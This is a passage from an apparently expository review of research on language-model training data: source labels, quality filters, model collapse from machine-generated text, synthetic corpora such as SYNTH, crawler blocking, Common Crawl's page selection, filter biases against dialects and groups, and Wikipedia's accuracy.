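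The effect was small but grew with model size, becoming noticeable at about a billion parameters. It weakened when the sources were less consistently right or wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why, in one test, the model learned even more from a new source than from the reliable one. Perhaps it had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source. The model in this experiment learned more from a source that agreed with the rest of the training text, so a model could also learn more from a website that repeats common misconceptions than from one that corrects them.

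Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that labels also help a model remember useful information. They trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how much information each model stored per parameter. When seven eighths of the text consisted of biographies that almost never repeated, the models stored up to 20 times less from the useful biographies, which did recur. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful biography, without telling the models what it meant, reduced the loss to a factor of two. With three times as much exposure to the useful biographies, the loss disappeared.

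The junk in this experiment was useless but not false, so the result concerns wasted capacity more than misinformation. Highly repetitive junk did no harm, presumably because a model has to learn its few facts only once. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that developers could get the same benefit with web text by adding each site's domain name to its pages.

Several teams have since tried labelling training documents with their source. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts a domain name such as "en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of training, then leaves it out for the last 10% so that the model can work without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality brought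 no such gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough, though combining them with web addresses added nothing. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that source labels improved results on long prompts but not on short ones, because the models became worse at inferring the type of text from a few words.

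These studies measured learning speed and general performance, so they show that a source's name is useful information, but not that a model uses it to reject false claims. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) comes closer to testing this by giving trained models conflicting texts from different sources. The models favoured sources presumed to be more credible, but their stated preferences differed considerably from their actual choices. The paper also proposes extra training to stop repetition from influencing those choices, a problem much like that of Goldman's guru, whose followers add no evidence.

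Warning a model that a document is false may not stop it from absorbing the document's claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on invented documents that carried a notice saying they were false and, in some cases, a list of the false parts. When asked, the models could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy. Training on them still increased belief in the claims, although less than training on documents without warnings. Belief disappeared only when the text introduced its content as a "FALSE set of facts". A web page that debunks a myth at length may therefore strengthen the myth in a model trained on it, depending on how the page is written.

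### What quality filters select

Developers usually use filters to keep bad text out, so the training data depends heavily on what a filter treats as good. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one of the best-known examples, FineWeb-Edu. Its developers had a language model, Llama 3, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They then trained a smaller program to imitate those scores and applied it to FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), keeping pages with a score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion.

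Models trained on text filtered for educational quality did much better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and ARC, which has grade-school science questions. On MMLU, they matched models trained on another open corpus while using almost ten times fewer tokens. Some of this gain may reflect the similarity between educational pages and exams. Educational quality probably correlates with accuracy to some degree, since people check textbooks more than advertisements. But like the simpler filters for Common Crawl, this one does not check claims, so an outdated textbook chapter can pass while a blunt forum post that corrects it fails. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) also searched for better training sets in *DataComp-LM*, and filters of this kind have become common.

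Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, further trained finished models on Twitter posts they considered junk. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, popular posts, which were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while the comparison posts were over 100 tokens long and had none. For the second, a language model picked out posts with superficial topics or an attention-seeking style, such as clickbait. Neither definition required a post to be false, although the second included conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims.

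Under the first definition of junk, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on the harder ARC questions fell steadily as the share of junk rose, from 72.1% with no junk to 57.2% with only junk. The models increasingly skipped steps in their reasoning. Further training on instructions and clean text repaired only part of the damage. The comparison posts also lowered accuracy, since the model had scored 77.2% before training on any of the tweets.

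Posts that were junk by the second definition, which is closer to a measure of truth, did much less damage. Accuracy was 76.6% with no junk, 77.6% with 80% junk and 67.7% when all the posts were junk. Replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts was apparently enough to prevent the decline on this test. A filter meant only to protect reasoning might do better to remove short viral posts than dubious ones, but that would do little about long, carefully written falsehoods.

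### Unwanted text that makes a model easier to correct

Removing bad text can also do harm, because a model may need examples of something to recognise it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25% of the total. Quality here meant freedom from toxicity, as scored from 0 to 100 by an automatic tool.

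The models trained on 10% 4chan posts were more toxic at first, with an average score of 49.5 on one test, compared with 41.4 for models trained on clean text alone. They became less toxic than the others when the researchers steered both groups by shifting their internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxicity. With weak steering, the score fell to 16.3 for the 4chan models and 36.3 for the others, while general language performance dropped by almost the same amount in both. The 4chan models had a similar advantage after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

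Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so a developer can suppress it with fewer side effects. Whether the same holds for falsehood is an open question. A rude post can still be accurate, and a model can probably recognise an insult from its wording more easily than it can recognise a wrong date.

Wrong answers can be useful when the training procedure treats them as wrong. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on correct answers to science questions and another on incorrect ones. They then chose the answer to which the first copy assigned a high probability and the second a low one. Accuracy rose from 60% to 81%, whereas training on correct answers alone raised it to 66%. A few hundred wrong answers produced most of the improvement,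 and plausible mistakes worked better than absurd ones.

Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and only needed help separating correct answers from plausible mistakes, since a few hundred wrong answers cannot have taught it much science. Some of the gain may also come from learning how the test's writers phrase wrong options. The method only chooses among given answers and cannot easily write new ones. It also requires someone to have marked the wrong answers as wrong, and most of the web lacks such labels.

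## Experiments with machine-generated training text

Most model-written text on the web has no label. The theory of model collapse predicts serious damage if each model is trained only on its predecessor's output, and much less if the original text stays in the training data. Researchers have tested this on language models and image generators, and later experiments resemble real model development more closely than the earliest ones did.

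### Chains of models without the original text

Shumailov, Gal and colleagues released their experiment in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2024. They finetuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced a generated dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and generated another, and the process continued up to a ninth generation.

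Every generation was tested on real Wikipedia text and scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. When the models trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, which adds about 0.34 to the cross-entropy loss. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, performance declined only slightly. OPT-125m had scored 115 before any finetuning, so even the degraded models had learned a good deal about Wikipedia articles from generated text.

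Some of the output became stranger than the averages indicate. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Revival architecture, with some muddled dates. The ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, the models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with a small amount that it would almost never have produced. Errors were replacing rare items from the real articles.

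The method of generating text probably made the decline worse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which follows several continuations at once and favours the most probable. Like a low temperature, it reduces variety before any retraining. It also tends to produce repetitive text, but repetition does not explain the whole result, since perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repeated phrases.

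### Keeping the old text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with keeping it. They trained a new model from scratch every time, on short stories simple enough for a kindergarten child. These are some of their losses on real test stories:

| Model and temperature | First model | Fourth, old text kept | Fourth, old text replaced | Tenth, old text replaced |
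|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same model, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not reported |

Sampling at a low temperature can help a model outperform its sources, as in the chess experiments, but here doing so repeatedly severely degraded the models. A loss of 9.85 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 19,000 tokens. Each model was trained only on the most likely stories the previous model could generate, so it became very bad at predicting other stories.

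The loss fell slightly when the old stories stayed in the collection, but this does not mean that the generated stories taught the models anything new, because each later model also trained on a larger collection and so for longer. In a smaller experiment with a fifth of the stories, one pass over the originals gave a loss of 2.56, and repeating that pass three times lowered it to 1.99. Adding three rounds of generated stories to the originals gave 2.28, so repeating the originals helped more. Replacing the old stories with generated ones worked poorly even with more training text. When the generated set grew as fast as the accumulated one but contained no original stories, the fourth GPT-2 model still had a loss of 2.18.

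GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. The stories contain simple language and few obscure facts, so average loss on them barely measures the rare knowledge that should vanish first. Results on other kinds of data were more mixed. For models of molecular shapes, keeping the old data held the error steady over eight rounds. For a generator of human faces, the error still rose, but much more slowly than when generated data replaced the old data. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

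### A fixed training budget

If all the data is kept, each model trains on more than the last, which takes more and more computing. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) therefore added a third method, in which the collection keeps growing but each model trains on a sample of constant size. They tried all three methods on bell curves, on a more flexible way of estimating a distribution, and on finetuning a language model. Replacing the data again led to collapse, and keeping everything again held the error stable. With samples of constant size, performance declined gradually.

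Schaeffer and colleagues, whose group overlaps with this one, instead described an error that stabilises. However, a slow rise and an eventual plateau can look alike over a few generations.

With a fixed training budget, a rare fact can remain in the collection but be left out of a model's training sample. If every generation adds as much text as the original collection held, the tenth model's sample is drawn from ten times as much text as it can use. A fact that appears once in the original text then has a 10% chance of being in the sample.

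Of the three methods, the fixed budget is closest to real practice, since old text stays available but developers train on only part of what they collect. These loops still lack some features of real practice: people go on writing, developers filter what they collect, and the generated text comes from many models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies models that unintentionally learn from one another, a case that few earlier experiments covered.

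A longer experiment in *SIGMA* (2026) suggests that slow losses can continue for some time. Every generation started again from the same base model and trained on a fixed-size mixture of real and generated text, but the range of outputs still narrowed, mildly but consistently, through 50 generations. However, results from different laboratories are hard to combine. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, call the evidence fragmented because researchers use different tools, tests and measures of collapse.

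### Fluent text with failing facts

A model trained on generated text can lose facts long before its writing looks wrong. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly finetuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text of which 25%, 50% or 100% was generated. After each round they asked it questions from five subjects, including geography and world religions. Its accuracy held up at first, but then it gave more and more wrong answers, still in the correct format, and in the worst case it became incoherent. The wrong answers began within the first few rounds when all the text was generated, and much later when only 25% was.

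The prompt format also affected how soon the model's performance broke down. In a test on American history with half the training text machine-generated, the model broke down by the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but it stayed above chance until about the eighth when the prompt only asked for a short answer. A developer who used only short-answer prompts would notice the problem later.

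Keisha and colleagues slowed the decline in accuracy by training on text about religion and testing on the same subject. Accuracy fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points when the training text was general. This suggests that real text helps models retain the facts it covers, and perhaps few others.

The study is small, with only 100 questions per subject, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. None of the three mixtures was entirely real text, so some of the decline may come from repeatedly finetuning a chat model on fragments of encyclopedia articles. But repeated finetuning cannot easily explain why the decline came earlier in mixtures with more generated text.

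Image generators can lose originality in a similar way. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then trained each later model only on images generated by the one before it. They measured the distance between every new image and the most similar image in its model's training set. Early models made images that were clearly new, but after several rounds the models only copied their training images.

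The number of training images stayed the same, but they increasingly formed clusters of near-duplicates, so the next model had less to learn and could memorise more of it. The decline was slower with 32,768 starting images than with a few thousand. With only 1,024, even the first model copied its training images. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the variety of a training set and the logarithm of their originality score. Part of that correlation arises because both measures depend on distances between neighbouring images. Choosing more varied images for each training set slowed the shift towards copying, which is better evidence that the loss of variety contributed to it.

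The quality and variety of the images deteriorated long before variance could vanish completely, the slow outcome that many proofs describe.

### Rewriting, distilling and writing from memory

Developers also generate training text on purpose, and the results depend on where the text's information comes from. Suppose a single web page gives the birthday of a minor painter, and a developer has a model rewrite the page as a question and answer. The date is in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it, and the new text will be about as accurate as the page.

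The developer can instead ask a stronger model about the painter and train a smaller model on its answer, a method called distillation. The smaller model learns the facts in the stronger model's answer, but also any mistakes in it.

If a model instead writes about the painter from memory and its successor trains on the result, the text adds no new information. The model has probably guessed the date, for the reason Kalai and Vempala gave, and its successor trains on the guess as data. The chains above resemble this much more than they resemble rewriting, so their results do not show that rewriting is harmful.

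Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to compare rewriting with freer generation. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrote pages from Common Crawl, either in the style of a good encyclopedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote "textbooks" from outlines based on web pages, drawing most of the content from what it had learned in training.

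Pretraining on rewritten pages alone was no faster than pretraining on ordinary web text. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks helped after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did harm. Kang and colleagues saw some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict in the textbook results, but no such decline with rewritten pages. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text than smaller ones.

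The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the ordinary web text was unfiltered. Asking a model for clear, well-organised English also removes clutter, so some of the gain may come from cleaning rather than generation. The study mainly measured loss on other text, not whether what the models had learned was true. It also covered only one round of training on generated text, so it cannot show what would happen if its models generated the training text for later ones.

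*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies models finetuned on unchecked examples they generated themselves. Performance stayed within 3% of the starting level when up to 20% of the data was generated, and fell by 8% to 15% once the share passed 30%. Larger models tolerated a higher share of generated data, and mathematical reasoning declined most.

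These thresholds deserve little weight. The paper reports about 180 runs for its main experiment, but the design it describes (five tasks, six mixtures and three repeats) would give 90 runs. It also describes the work of Shumailov and colleagues as a study of images, although their main experiment used text. Its 30% threshold is different from the roughly 30% share that Kang and colleagues found best for rewritten pages, because those pages carry information from a human source.

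### A corpus written almost entirely by models

*It's All Training* (2026), a report from the AI developer PleIAs and several universities, describes SYNTH, a training corpus of generated text. Its makers started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, or about 80 million tokens, and turned them into almost 80 billion tokens. For each passage, one model wrote questions in different styles and languages. Another model was given the passage and a related one, and wrote an answer and its reasoning. Other parts of the corpus cover arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

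A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply. Without these questions, every answer in the corpus would have been confident, and a model trained on it would have learned to always answer confidently. Including them addresses the guessing habit that Kalai and colleagues attribute to how developers test models.

With the same model design and amount of computing, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than models trained on Wikipedia or on educational documents. On open-ended questions, its lead was 11 to 14 points. Extra facts cannot explain its lead over the Wikipedia model, which was trained on far more of the encyclopedia, about 9 billion tokens, repeated some 17 times.

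Practice at answering questions probably explains some of the difference. SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, while the other models were trained on such material only briefly, at the end. Those models scored no better than chance on one standard exam. SYNTH also contains skills distilled from stronger models, which got much of their knowledge from the web. A corpus like this reduces the amount of human text used to train the final model, but the models that generated the corpus still depended on a great deal of it.

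The SYNTH models were competitive with other small models trained on 80 to 700 times as much text, but they did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge because their source material was limited. Rewriting a passage a thousand times does not add missing facts or correct errors, so a mistake in one of the 58,698 articles could appear in hundreds of differently worded answers.

According to *It's All Training*, earlier corpora of generated textbooks lacked variety because they used a single kind of prompt, and Microsoft, whose Phi models pioneered the approach, later went back to including selected web pages. SYNTH's makers instead separately varied the type of question, its difficulty, the imagined user and the style.

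### How good a checker has to be

Generated text is safer to train on if someone removes the mistakes first. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* with the task of computing eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) for small matrices. After training on 200,000 correct examples, their generator came within 1% of the right answer on only 20.2% of problems.

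When the generator produced 50 candidate answers to a problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time. The generator often produced a correct answer but rated a wrong one more probable, so an outside check could improve accuracy a lot.

The researchers then trained new models on the generator's answers. A model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the generator had learned from, was worse than the generator. When a perfect checker kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

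A mediocre checker was enough to avoid the decline. Let φ be the probability that the checker keeps a correct answer and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Feng and colleagues score a checker by

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

A perfect checker scores 1, and one that keeps answers at random scores 0.5. For questions with two possible answers, if a share *p* of the generated answers is wrong, the correct answers outnumber the wrong ones after checking exactly when *p* is below the checker's score, p*. In the paper's theory, a model trained on unlimited data from the checked answers is always right when *p* is below p* and always wrong when it is above. As in Condorcet's theorem, the outcome depends on whether the majority is correct, but here the checker can change which answers are in the majority.

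In the eigenvalue experiment, new models began to outperform the generator when the checkers scored about 0.65. The checkers kept every correct answer, so at that score they also kept about 54% of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the remaining answers were correct. The new models still outperformed the generator, perhaps because the wrong answers were scattered and many were close. Two thirds of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth.

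In a second experiment, Llama 2 summarised news articles and Llama 3, a stronger model that wrote better summaries, chose which ones to keep. This worked about as well as choosing at random. Keeping the summaries that were most predictable to Llama 2 worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that this method selected examples that were easy to learn. They also point out that Llama 2 was summarising articles it had not trained on, which brought in new information.

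The best selection method compared each generated summary with one written by a professional. A model trained on the top eighth of the generated summaries outperformed one trained on all the human summaries. However, the score measured shared words, so it rewarded resemblance to the human summary and did not test whether either was true. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* likewise finds that an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse. Being better at a task did not make Llama 3 better at judging another model's attempts, which is a reason to test such a verifier before relying on it.

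### Why models kept improving

Language models have become far better since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, although the web has been filling with generated text. This is good evidence that some generated text in the training data does not lead to a rapid and unavoidable collapse. It fits the experiments in which old text stays available, and it counts against treating the chains without human text as a forecast. Developers have also trained on generated text deliberately. *It's All Training* notes that many recent major models, including releases from MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA, used some form of rewriting.

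But the improvement doesn't prove that generated web pages did no harm, because much else changed at the same time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for the third. Developers also used more computing power, changed their filters and trained models on problems with checkable answers. Gains from these changes could easily hide a loss caused by generated text. Some developers also still have older crawls, an advantage that Shumailov and colleagues predicted for those who started early.

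Progress on mathematics and programming tests is especially weak evidence about rare knowledge. A model can improve greatly at both while forgetting the birthdays of minor painters, and few popular tests would detect the loss. The period is also short compared with the time scales in the theory. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves, for a simple model, that gradually reducing the share of real data in each generation fails in the long run, so a few good generations do not rule out later failure.

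A more direct test would be to train two identical models on equal amounts of recent web text, one with machine-generated pages and one without, and ask both about facts that appear on only one or two human-written pages. Researchers would first have to work out which recent pages people wrote.

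## Audits of the human source material

Some human writing is missing from a corpus even before filtering because some website owners turn away crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. They usually do so with a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers that should stay out, but compliance is voluntary.

### Which sites keep crawlers out

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable with 710 it considers sources of misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reliable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reliable sites doing so had been 23% in September 2023. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found a similar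 gap for OpenAI's main crawler. Of the news outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

Both audits took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so they are not independent. But the gap is so wide that occasional misjudgements by the raters are very unlikely to explain it.

The effect of blocking on training text is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb's text from highly rated news outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. That share was already very small, and blocking may not be the only cause of the drop. Over a similar period, the share of FineWeb that scored well for educational quality rose slightly. Some newspapers, including *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal*, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licence but block others, so a developer who pays can still get the text.

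The restrictions spread quickly at first. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three open corpora. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens from sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%. These figures overstate what any single developer lost, because barring one crawler was enough for a site to count as restricted. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a later study found that the growth in restrictions had slowed and that a small but increasing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers.

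### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl cannot collect every web page that remains open to crawlers. Baack (2024) interviewed its director and its main engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. In August 2023, Common Crawl's database held 25 billion web addresses, but it stopped each crawl at about three billion pages.

Since 2017, Common Crawl has ranked web domains mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a domain can be reached through links from other domains. Each other domain adds 1/*d* to the score, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path from it. If 100 domains link directly to a domain and another 1,000 reach it in two links, it scores 100 + 500 = 600. The crawler is more likely to visit high-scoring domains and takes more pages from them, with some preference for addresses it has not visited recently.

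Harmonic centrality measures attention, so a link from a page that ridicules a site counts as much as a link from one that recommends it, and a thousand sites that copied the same list of links count a thousand times. It therefore has the weakness Goldman saw in counting a guru's followers. Common Crawl's staff sensibly prefer it because it resists spam better than other measures of centrality, but that has little to do with accuracy.

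The staff told Baack that their archive is not a copy of the web. About half of the addresses in each monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one. The crawler rarely saves PDFs, the format of many scientific papers and official reports. It also misses pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that over half of the documents in several popular mixed corpora have at least one duplicate.

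### Languages and places

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 50.5% of the million most-visited websites are mainly in English, 6.2% in Japanese and 6.0% in Spanish. A 2025 sample of Common Crawl had a broadly similar mix, though with more German. Training corpora have often been much more heavily English. English made up about 93% of the training text for GPT-3 (2020) and 90% for Llama 2 (2023), according to figures that Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) collected in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*. Developers' choices therefore contributed a great deal to the dominance of English in those models.

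Nayeem and Rafiei compared varieties of English using 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora they checked. American spellings made up 73% of the total in Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books. In 21 datasets used for later training, American forms made up 76% of the total, and 81% in the data about people's preferences and safety.

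The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so these shares roughly match the two countries' populations. Including India, Nigeria and other countries whose schools and courts adopted British conventions makes the imbalance clearer. A corpus with a lot of American spelling probably also has a lot about American law and schools.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked at location more directly in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, an audit of C4. C4 is a widely used English corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. In a sample of its pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 US pages there were 34 from India, one from the Philippines, and fewer than one each from Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Counting pages by server location exaggerates the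 gap to an unknown degree, because a business in Lagos can rent a server in Virginia.

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to find out who had written the sites. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among individuals, the most common occupations were in the arts, design and media.

They then tested ten filters on other pages from the same sites. A filter meant to keep only English can also remove English writing. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from eastern Asia as pages from northern Europe, although every page had already passed a basic test for English. Some of the removed pages contained product or place names that the detector treated as non-English, and others had a translation beside the English text. A country's wealth did not significantly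 predict how often its pages were removed.

### What a list of forbidden words removes

C4 excludes every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, most of them sexual. This filter removed about 8% of the pages that had survived the other filters, but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into groups by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

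They also used software that guesses a text's dialect to estimate that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. But when Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had native speakers check the software's labels for *Data Caricatures*, fewer than half of the C4 texts labelled as African American English had recognisable features of the dialect. Many of the labelled texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Among the texts in the filtered corpus that had such features, about half did not seem to come from a native speaker. The removal rate for ordinary writing by African Americans is therefore unknown.

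The broader finding is better supported. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American texts than mainstream ones. Software classified 0.07% of C4 as African American texts, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which was selected for educational quality.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) looked at mentions of people instead of dialect. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so this figure is not the filters'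 general error rate.

### How a rule about style removes a group's writing

A filter can exclude a group even if no developer mentions that group. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) showed how this happens by rebuilding the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

The filter learns from two sets of text. One contains Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the forum Reddit, and the other contains random pages from Common Crawl. The filter gives each word or short phrase a weight based on which set it is more typical of. To score a new page, it adds up the weights of the words and phrases on the page and converts the total into an estimated probability that the page came from the first set.

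Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 percentage points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. A piece about a presidential election scored about 40 points higher than one about holidays and clothes.

OpenAI's developers did not use a simple cutoff. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues described a random rule that keeps a page with score *s* with probability

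1 / (2 − s)⁹

An election piece that scores 0.90 has a 42% chance of staying, while the Christmas column, which scores 0.36, has about a 1% chance.

Topics, styles and resources differ between schools, so the rule affects some groups more than others. Newspapers from entirely rural counties scored about 7 points lower than those from entirely urban ones, even after the researchers allowed for house prices, education and school size. At a score of 0.50, losing 7 points cuts a page's chance of staying by about a third. Newspapers from wealthier and better-educated areas also scored higher. Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

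Penalising personal and local writing might be justified if the filter selected accurate text, but on news, at least, it did not. Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores.

### Wikipedia

Filters like this one use Wikipedia as a model of good text, and developers also train on it directly. The best-known test of its accuracy is *Internet Encyclopaedias Go Head to Head*, which the journalist Jim Giles published in *Nature* in 2005. Experts reviewed 42 pairs of science articles without knowing which came from Wikipedia and which from the Encyclopaedia Britannica. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three per article). Each encyclopedia had four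 serious errors.

Britannica's 2006 response, *Fatally Flawed*, objected that *Nature* had sent reviewers shortened or rearranged versions of some articles, had taken others from a yearbook and a children's edition, and had not checked the reviewers' complaints. *Nature* stood by the study. If Britannica was right about the altered articles, some of the 123 faults counted against it were not its own, and its lead was larger than reported. The study also covered only science.

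A later study of drug information suggests that omissions are now the larger problem. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring et al., 2014) compared articles with standard pharmacology textbooks and found them 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete.

Coverage is also uneven across people and places. About a fifth of the biographies in English Wikipedia are about women. Of the ten people it mentions most, seven are US presidents and one, Queen Victoria, is a woman. Part of this imbalance comes from the published sources editors rely on, which covered women less. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that most editors are men, that few live in rural areas, and that a small number of people write most of the text. The English edition has over seven million articles, while many of the roughly 300 other editions have fewer than ten thousand.

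Wikipedia would be much less accurate if it averaged its contributors' opinions. Its rules require editors to support disputed statements with published sources and to settle disagreements by argument rather than by vote, and they forbid editors to add their own research. Suppose ten editors believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and one cites the state government's website for Harrisburg. A majority vote would make the article wrong, but under Wikipedia's rules the one editor should win. This procedure only requires one person to find a good source and others to accept it, whereas Condorcet's theorem requires most voters to be right. Anyone can also reverse a bad edit, because the software keeps every earlier version.

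Wikipedia's editing procedure corrects errors only if someone looks for them. In 2005, a false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations stayed in his Wikipedia biography for about four months. The procedure also depends on who takes part. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Shi and colleagues found that articles edited by politically mixed groups were of higher quality than those edited by one-sided or moderate groups. This finding is a correlation and relies on Wikipedia's own quality ratings, but it supports the idea that a range of critical viewpoints catches more errors.

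### Wrong labels and agreeable answers

Developers also rely on people to label examples and rate answers, and errors in this work can affect both what a model learns and how researchers judge it. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. A program flagged doubtful labels, and crowd workers then checked them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A modest increase in the share of mislabelled ImageNet examples would have reversed the ranking of two well-known models.

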